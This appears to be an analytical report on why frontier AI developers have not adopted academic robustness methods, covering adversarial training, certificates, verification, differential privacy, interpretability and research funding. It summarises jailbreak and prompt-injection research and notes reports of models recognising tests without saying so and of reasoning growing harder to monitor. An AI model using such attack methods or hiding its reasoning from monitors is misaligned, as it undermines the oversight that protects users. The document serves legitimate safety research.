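Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open models, lists weight-averaged reward models among the sources of reward used in training. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and was not a frontier model, so the report shows that a frontier developer adopted the technique but not that Gemini uses it.

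## Weighing the explanations for non-adoption

Of the four methods, frontier developers report using only adversarial training, and only in altered form. Researchers attribute this to heavy computing requirements, unrealistic threat models, open-ended outputs, missing specifications, lost capability and weak commercial incentives, and some think the methods need more work. Each explanation applies to at least one method, but a barrier can exist without being the reason developers haven't adopted the method. One way to test an explanation is to ask whether removing that barrier alone would lead a developer to adopt the method in its original form.

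Nobody can run that experiment on a frontier developer. In some cases, though, a barrier has shrunk or never applied to one kind of system, and what developers did there is evidence. In other cases, choosing between explanations is a matter of judgement. The evidence also depends on what companies disclose. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that academics can publish an attack because it reveals a weakness, while companies have little reason to describe their defences in similar detail.

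### Computing cost

Cost explains non-adoption most convincingly for Bayesian ensembles, which multiply the expense of training and running a model. Without that expense, developers would probably use them, because averaging the predictions of separately trained networks usually improves both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. For Gemma 3, Google used a related method that is cheap to run, averaging the weights of reward models.

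Adversarial training now takes much less compute than it once did. No frontier developer reports training against attacks on embeddings, though these would be a small expense for a company like OpenAI that trains a separate attacking model. Developers may doubt that the method works at scale, since its inventors could not afford to try it on the largest open models. If searching over text took no compute, developers would probably attack the current weights before every update, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, but they would still have no reason to bring back the perturbation ball.

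In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that most certification methods either failed to scale to large datasets or added a lot of computation. But erase-and-check takes fairly little computation when the attacker only adds a short suffix, and no developer reports using it. Extra sampling would do little to extend a guarantee against changed tokens.

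Even unlimited computation would not give a verifier the specification it lacks.

### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues gave an early warning about threat models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They identified well over fifty papers that set the same rules for the attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that no person could notice, and found none.

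Real attackers usually don't have to keep their changes subtle. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop the video to get past a copyright detector, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with the cropping. A spammer composes the whole message and has no original to stay close to. An attacker could stop a self-driving car from recognizing a stop sign by knocking the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, unlike the subtle alterations that researchers often warned about.

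Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the network makes a mistake. Adversarial training makes this attack easier. The attacker would need about 8 images on average against the adversarially trained 2017 CIFAR-10 network, compared with 21 against the same design after ordinary training.

Robustness to perturbations inside the norm ball did not extend to simple changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of MNIST images, leaving the digits readable, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues failed every time. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, they typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

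Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how attackers behave. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also obtained records from a security company whose image-based detector is built to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that might have been adversarial examples.

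The attackers used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They restyled the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Nothing suggested that anyone had used a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues say that only the attackers could know for certain. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

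The way the study selected pages weakens this evidence. It examined pages the detector was uncertain about, but a good gradient attack often makes a network confidently wrong, and the study would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted. The study also predates the spread of chatbots and AI coding agents. Coding agents can now write gradient attacks, which makes it easier to carry out an attack that once needed an expert.

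Two other papers support the same conclusion as the phishing study. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* collects 32 security incidents involving AI and traces many of them to neglect of ordinary security practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that network intruders normally can't see the gradients of the systems meant to detect them, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit there.

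Companies also rarely depend on one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of spam defence at Facebook. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour, and only the last examines the content. A blocked attacker often can't tell which layer was responsible. A more robust content classifier would improve only one part of that system.

### The ball as a first test

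Defenders of the perturbation ball never presented it as a full account of real attacks. Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique but added a dissent, arguing that research on small changes to inputs is useful basic science that may later help security. In his view, the importance of errors depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, not on how many inputs cause them.

The norm ball, which limits how much an attacker can change an input, was meant as a toy problem that made robustness easy to measure, in the hope that its solution would work elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, report that the best solutions trained models directly to resist changes within the ball, and that this resistance didn't seem to carry over to other threat models.

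This objection is stronger against using the ball as a training target than against using it as a minimum test, but developers who want to protect a product need a training target.

If attackers kept their changes to an input within a fixed distance of the original, developers would probably adopt adversarial training in its original form, because they already train on the attacks they expect. They might also use certificates in the filters for the most dangerous requests. Verification would gain little, since its robustness benchmarks already assume such an attacker.

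### Problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that the switch to language models made the research problems themselves worse. They published the argument in 2025 and again, nearly unchanged, at the ICML conference in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the first version they warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress, and in the second they say that this may already be happening. By 2026, two of the four researchers, Rando and Carlini, worked at Anthropic.

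The first difficulty is defining a successful attack. If a user types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the attack has revealed nothing new. It is also unclear what an attacker should be allowed to do. Researchers now study attackers who fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals. Studying this attack on an image classifier would be pointless, since anyone who can retrain the classifier can make it inaccurate.

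Adversarial training and certificates both relied on knowing what the attacker could change and what counted as an error. For language models these definitions are vague, which makes the problem harder to solve. Rando and colleagues add that the strongest attacks on language models still come from people, not from automated search.

Evaluation is another problem. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, both will miss the same harmful replies, and the defence can score almost perfectly without being secure. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

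The same problem appears in areas unrelated to the four methods. "Unlearning" originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and exact solutions exist. For language models it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can draw an exact line between the two. This suggests that the task changed, not just that the four methods had flaws.

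Carlini had made a similar case to alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers in ten years on small changes to images, and said the field had made very limited progress. One example was a defence published that year at a leading security conference. It classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and its accuracy seemed to rise under attack. Carlini changed one character in the attack code, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

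When asked, Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images. An image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt may have only a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has much less to vary. But Carlini could test an image defence in two days, and thought that nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. Someone might therefore build a text defence that works without being able to show that it does.

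### Where outputs or goals are simple

Anthropic's safety classifiers can help test whether open-ended outputs explain the non-adoption. Like the classifiers of the 2010s, they return a score, not free text. If free text were the main obstacle, the original methods should appear in these systems first. The papers that describe the classifiers report no perturbation ball, certificate, proof or posterior. However, the classifiers still take unrestricted text as input, and the definition of harm is still vague.

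Prompt injection also tests the missing-specification explanation. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's goal is often clear, because a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent the email the attacker wanted. Developers have also come closest to the original form of adversarial training here, with OpenAI's automated attacker. A checkable goal seems to help, though it did not restore the limit on which changes an attacker can make.

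A clear specification helps verification much less. The requirement "the label must not change" is precise, but proving it is still difficult, even for small transformers. Even with an exact definition of harm, a certificate's guarantee would cover only a few tokens.

### Four objections to the pessimistic account

Rando and colleagues discuss several alternative views, including that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy versions and turned to real security. Researchers could have restricted attacks on text, much as a norm ball limits changes to an image, for example by allowing only short prefixes, but they mostly chose not to. This explains why progress is harder to measure, but it doesn't give developers a method to adopt.

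Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier must never label a cat as guacamole but must still recognise real guacamole, while a language model should never explain how to build a bomb in any context. Some researchers therefore look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's internal activations. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, and that similar detectors for images eventually failed.

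The 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers is a partial answer, because its probe reads the guarded model's activations and attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability. That is a better result than the history of image detectors would suggest, but these attackers couldn't see the weights, while the people who broke the image detectors usually could.

Some argue that layers of safeguards are enough if they make failure unlikely. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test defences that are complicated and secret. These defences may appear secure partly because outsiders do not know how they work.

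The remaining objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this is probably true of typical attacks but say that the worst case has barely improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that worst-case robustness is improving slowly and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Later results, such as Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests of GPT-6 Astra, are better. These gains help users, though an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

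### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in the same month as Rando and colleagues, but put more emphasis on a remedy. They blame much of the decade's lack of progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark scores without testing their defences rigorously. They want academics to separate robustness from the harder question of what counts as harmful.

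One proposal is to test only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers then know that some input reveals the key, so a failed search shows that the attack is weak, not that the model is secure.

Image researchers relied on a check for flawed tests of a defence. An attacker with no limit on changes can always fool an image classifier by swapping in another picture, so if a defence survives an unlimited attack, the test must be flawed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so the same check can't distinguish a strong model from a weak attack.

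Schwinn and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. Defences that worked against bounded perturbations failed against changes of colour or weather, and a defence that protects a secret key might fail just as badly in a real product. People found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could make many models comply, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. With text, defenders can also use a second model to evaluate the meaning of a reply, which image labels did not allow.

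Simpler objectives would probably improve the research more than they would increase adoption. Researchers could see which attacks and defences work under fixed conditions, but a developer would still have to find out whether those results hold for a trillion-parameter model with real users.

### Lost capability

A developer can work out roughly when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Take the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, which lost 7.9 percentage points on ordinary images and kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its creators reported. Suppose an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. If attackers supply a share q of all images, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when

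45.8 × q > 7.9 × (1 − q),

which means when q is above about 15%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another network, with a threshold of 7.1%.

Few products face attacks that often, but some errors do more damage than others. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold in this example falls to 1.7%. The trade could make sense for a filter that guards against weapons questions even if it is a bad one for a general assistant.

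Lost capability doesn't explain much of why language model developers haven't adopted these methods. Google DeepMind found no noticeable loss when it trained Gemini on prompt injections, so developers can avoid most of the loss by changing the method. Chen and colleagues' certified detector raised no false alarms on their harmless test requests, yet no developer reports using it. Bayesian averaging often improves accuracy rather than reducing it.

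### Commercial incentives

Delaney and colleagues consider three reasons a company might do safety research: to improve its reputation, comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They leave out the values of staff and managers because it is unclear how these affect the choice between research areas.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback does well on all three. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot far more helpful and less likely to embarrass its developer. Robustness has commercial value too. Microsoft's reputation suffered when Bing Chat threatened users, and companies can't sell systems for surgery or driving without showing that the systems are reliable. Delaney and colleagues accept that robustness can reduce peak performance but think it will often be worthwhile anyway.

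Weak incentives are a poor explanation for what happened to adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its use on state-of-the-art models almost ubiquitous, while formal verification has seen little use in production. The same companies, under the same commercial pressure, adopted the method they could adapt to their products.

Incentives matter more for proofs, which belong to the safety-by-design research that Delaney and colleagues expect companies to neglect. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that companies may fear progress in interpretability because it could lead to rules that rely on interpretability. Companies could fear progress in verification for the same reason, since regulators can't require a proof until someone knows how to produce one.

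A legal requirement for certificates would probably lead some companies to adopt certification, but they could choose a property that is easy to certify and has little to do with real misuse. Customers in medicine might pay for better-calibrated uncertainty estimates, but a developer could probably satisfy them with methods that don't need a posterior.

### Unfinished or unsuited

Supporters of the academic methods can answer that ten or fifteen years is a short time. Verification and Bayesian sampling have both become much faster. On this view, developers are waiting for tools that don't exist yet.

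Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) take a version of this position in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They are certification researchers themselves, and the "yet" is deliberate, but their criticism is severe. A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input, so even an adversarial example can be certified.

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label 75% of the vote. With two labels and noise of σ = 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing certifies every possible image to a radius of 0.34, although the classifier has learned nothing. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users and designing them around particular applications.

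More research could fix some of these problems, but there is little room for improvement on text. On short requests, Chen and colleagues' certificates already cover nearly as many changes as can be made without altering the meaning. Certificates for longer prompts could cover more changes, but not a complete rewrite.

Adversarial training and Bayesian methods have better prospects. Stronger automated attackers would bring adversarial training closer to the original min-max method, and researchers may learn to compress the many sampled networks used in Bayesian methods into a few.

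### The barriers compared

The table estimates how much closer each method would come to adoption in its original form if one barrier were removed and the others stayed. Removing "unfinished research" means improving the method while the task stays the same. "Evidence" marks entries that rest on a measured result or on what developers did where the barrier was already low.

| Barrier removed | Adversarial training | Certified robustness | Formal verification | Bayesian uncertainty |
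|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Some (judgement) | Little (evidence) | Little (judgement) | Large (judgement) |
| Unrealistic threat model | Large (judgement) | Some (judgement) | Little (evidence) | Not a barrier |
| Open-ended outputs | Little (evidence) | Little (evidence) | Little (evidence) | Little (evidence) |
| Missing specification | Some (evidence) | Little (evidence) | Little (evidence) | Not a barrier |
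| Lost capability | Little (judgement) | Little (evidence) | Little (judgement) | Little (evidence) |
| Weak incentive | Little (evidence) | Some (judgement) | Little (judgement) | Some (judgement) |
| Unfinished research | Some (judgement) | Little (evidence) | Little (judgement) | Some (judgement) |

Both entries marked "large" are judgements; the evidence mostly rules explanations out. Formal verification's barriers matter even though it has no entry above "little", because either barrier is enough to block it. A faster verifier would still have no definition of harmlessness to work from, and a perfect definition would be useless to a verifier that can't handle the model. If both barriers were removed, a developer could prove that a model is harmless and would have a strong reason to do so. For certificates to carry over, attackers would have to limit themselves to a few tokens, and running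 the model hundreds or thousands of times per request would have to become cheap.

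## Which academic safety work carries over

The barriers explain why some methods stayed out of frontier models, but a researcher choosing a project, or a funder paying for one, has to judge in advance whether a new method will get in. The methods that developers did adopt suggest five features to look for:

- The method works on free text.
- It adds only a small fraction to the cost of building or running a model.
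- It needs no formal specification.
- It improves as models improve.
- It helps even when it only partly succeeds.

The last feature separates methods that lower a failure rate from methods that have to cover every possible input. A classifier that stops 95% of jailbreaks is useful, but a proof that covers 95% of possible prompts is much less useful, because an attacker can search the other 5%.

### Preference learning and adaptive attacks

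Preference learning has most of these features. Developers don't have to define a good reply, and a reward model that makes mistakes can still improve an assistant. Better language models can also make some of the comparisons between replies. The added cost may no longer be small, because developers now do more training after pretraining, but they seem willing to pay for a safety method that also improves the product.

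Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an imperfect example of academic work carrying over, because it came partly from industry. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, building on earlier university work.

Testing defences against adaptive attacks became standard in research on image classifiers, and the practice carried over to text almost unchanged because it doesn't depend on the type of input. The attacks use compute during testing, not on every user's request, and finding a single successful jailbreak is useful to developers even if the testers miss others.

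The attacks also get stronger as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, three months early. The company had compared an automated system with the reward programmes it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic was judging its own system, but the result suggests that automated attackers are catching up with the human groups that did so much better in 2025.

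### Differential privacy in VaultGemma

Differential privacy is harder to explain with the five features. It is a mathematical guarantee with a formal specification, and it makes models worse, yet Google trained a language model with it from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting open model, which has 1 billion parameters.

The guarantee addresses the risk that a language model will repeat private details from its training data. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training:

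P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ

- M is the training procedure, which includes random choices.
- D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one record blanked out. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped.
- S is any set of models that training could produce.
- ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stronger.

For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, ε is at most 2 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, blanking out one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus δ. Suppose a phone number appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the number in reply to some prompt. Training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.5 in a billion.

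Google got this guarantee by changing how each training step works:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every sequence in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no sequence can have a large effect.
3. Add up the gradients and add random noise in proportion to that limit.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of sequences in a batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. Google trained a very small model on 2,048 of its TPU chips, using 100,000 updates with batches of about 518,000 sequences. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset. Sinha and McKenna (2025) add in Google's announcement that the noise makes training less stable.

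The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as nonprivate models from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe. The large drop in factual recall is expected under the privacy guarantee, because private training can't easily distinguish a fact that appears in only a few sequences from a private detail.

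Google tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. The model reproduced none of these continuations, even approximately, while every ordinary version of Gemma reproduced some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this check probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

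The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text because it treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies of the phone number, the limit on the factor rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. In the worst case, the one-in-a-billion chance could become about one in 800.

Privacy in this sense could be specified because it is a property of the training procedure, so nobody has to decide what a reply means or whether it is harmful. The proof relies only on the shrinking and the noise, so it holds for a network of any size, much as the proof for randomized smoothing does. Google still had to choose what counts as a record, and it chose a sequence of 1,024 tokens. That is convenient to count, but people care about their own privacy, and one person's details may be spread over hundreds of sequences.

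A frontier developer trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but VaultGemma is far too small to be a frontier model. As far as published accounts show, no developer has applied the method to a frontier model.

### How well the features fit

| Method | Free text | Small added cost | No formal specification | Improves with models | Helps if partly successful | Use in frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
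| Preference learning | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used |
| Adaptive attacks as a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used |
| Training on attacks already found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used |
| Certified robustness | A few tokens | Rarely | No | No | Little | Absent |
| Formal verification | No | No | No | No | Little | Absent |
| Posterior over weights | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Absent |
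| Differential privacy | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | None reported |

Overhead alone almost perfectly predicts which of these seven methods carried over, but it doesn't explain why no developer reports using erase-and-check, one of the certificates with lower overhead. Erase-and-check covers only short added strings, so an attacker can choose another kind of attack.

VaultGemma also suggests that the third feature, needing a formal specification, is too strict, because that need is a problem only if nobody can write one. Differential privacy had a usable specification, but the loss of quality and the extra computation seem to keep it out of larger models. It also competes with less demanding measures, such as the ordinary changes to design and training that make newer versions of Gemma memorise less than older ones.

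### Interpretability on a shorter schedule

Interpretability, already a large part of the companies' published safety research, is now taking on the same features. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how a network works, by breaking it into components and describing how they interact, but that over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

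Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for example when they attacked real computer systems. Lindsey reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

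*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a language model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they can be wrong. But when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool pointed to cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so, and the team could then check those cases by other methods.

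Gross and colleagues found in their proofs about tiny transformers that an explanation meant to be full is much less useful when it is incomplete. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year before Anthropic announced a similar one. If both companies now do less of the long-term work, more of it falls to universities and their funders.

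### What funders paid for

Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported university research on adversarial robustness as a way to make AI safer. Ten of its grants totaled about $4.5 million. The largest was $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Mądry's research at MIT. Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington received $730,000, according to Good Ventures, a partner foundation. The other eight ranged from $114,000 for two graduate students at Santa Cruz to $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon.

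Open Philanthropy also gave $330,000 for the research of Zico Kolter, another Carnegie Mellon professor and a co-author of the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing. Kolter later co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG, an automated jailbreak search, and co-founded Gray Swan, whose attacks OpenAI and Anthropic use to test their models. The grant may not have caused either, but frontier developers took up his later work on attacks and testing rather than his earlier work on certificates.

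The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put more weight on guarantees. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system and provide rigorous evidence that the system met that definition, although NSF accepted that proving safety for every possible input might be impossible. The program excluded research on defending systems against adversaries.

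The first 11 projects received $10.9 million. Most of those NSF lists concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that learn to control something, and only two are mainly about generative AI. This makes sense because the programme asked for precise specifications, which engineers can write for a power grid.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against broad classes of attack rather than one attack at a time. A team led by Intel and Georgia Tech had what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems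 from trickery* (2024). DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

A DARPA official said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, mainly for computer vision. The public results on DARPA's *GARD* page are mostly for testing defences: a testbed, a software toolbox, a set of images with physical adversarial patches, and Google's collection of flawed defences for self-study.

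The newest American programme, *AI Forge* (2026), covers a broader range of attackers. DARPA runs it with NSF and a government standards centre, and it sets 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. They include defences against AI attackers that learn from repeated attempts, provably secure sandboxes for agents, and models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help. Another challenge is to limit the influence of corrupted training data, which is similar to what differential privacy does for a single record.

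In AI Forge's 15 challenges, DARPA does not ask for certificates that a model withstands small input changes or for proofs about a whole network's behaviour. It notes that attacks are no longer confined to subtle changes in data. University teams would get access to frontier-scale models and computing power, which most academic work on the four methods lacked. Projects can receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for ideas, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the programme's forum, listed no active projects or results.

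### Two readings of non-adoption

If frontier developers don't use a method, a funder could conclude that it is of little use, since the developers have the models, chips and staff to try it and have chosen not to. Another possibility is that the method mostly benefits people other than the company that would pay for it. Companies would then neglect it even if it worked, and outsiders should fund it.

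DARPA takes the second view, arguing that the problems in AI Forge lack an immediate commercial payoff and are therefore "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA has a reason to say this, since it is launching the programme. The claim has some support, because eight frontier companies attended the workshop where the challenges were agreed on, but agreeing that a problem matters commits a company to little.

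The absence of a safety method from frontier models is stronger evidence against it when the developer's customers would benefit from it. Customers want agents that resist prompt injection, so a developer that ignored an effective defence would risk losing business, and non-adoption is fairly strong evidence against the defence. Differential privacy protects people whose details appear in training data, and most of them don't choose which model to buy, so its absence from frontier models is weaker evidence that it is useless.

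It also matters whether anyone has tried the method at full scale, because an untested method hasn't failed. Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't afford to test training against embedding attacks at that scale. The ten Open Philanthropy grants together come to at most a few per cent of the cost of developing one leading system, so they could not have paid for a full-scale test either.

The most direct evidence that an academic method carries over would come from comparing it with the developer's existing safeguard on a current model, giving both the same budget and testing each against attackers who adapt to it. If the academic method loses, it is hard to justify funding it further as a safeguard. If it wins and developers still don't use it, neglect is the better explanation, and a funder could pay for the engineering or press for rules that require the method. It would also be a good sign if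 a developer kept using a method after the outside money ended.

On present evidence, the first reading fits certificates of robustness to changed tokens and proofs about whole language models, because their limits would remain even if someone else paid for the computing. The second is more plausible for differential privacy, adversarial training on embeddings and estimates of very rare failures. It also fits proofs about widely used software, which ARIA now funds, because everyone who runs the software benefits.

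### How far the inference goes

Seven methods are too few to establish a rule. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, so many different rules would fit the seven cases equally well. Some of the scores are also debatable.

The five features are easier to spot in hindsight. The researchers who applied preference learning to deep networks in 2017 tested it on video games and simulated robots. Someone scoring their work then could not have known that the method would work on free text, and might have rejected it. A funder who applied the features strictly would probably reject some early work that later mattered.

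The scores could also change because companies may be using methods they haven't disclosed. If a company revealed that it used certificates inside a filter, the row for certified robustness would change considerably.

Academic safety work can also be valuable without being used in frontier models. Formal verification has settled safety questions about small aircraft and power-grid networks, and DARPA designed GARD largely for military vision systems, which still receive images that an enemy can alter. The practices of language model developers are mostly irrelevant to a funder concerned with those systems.
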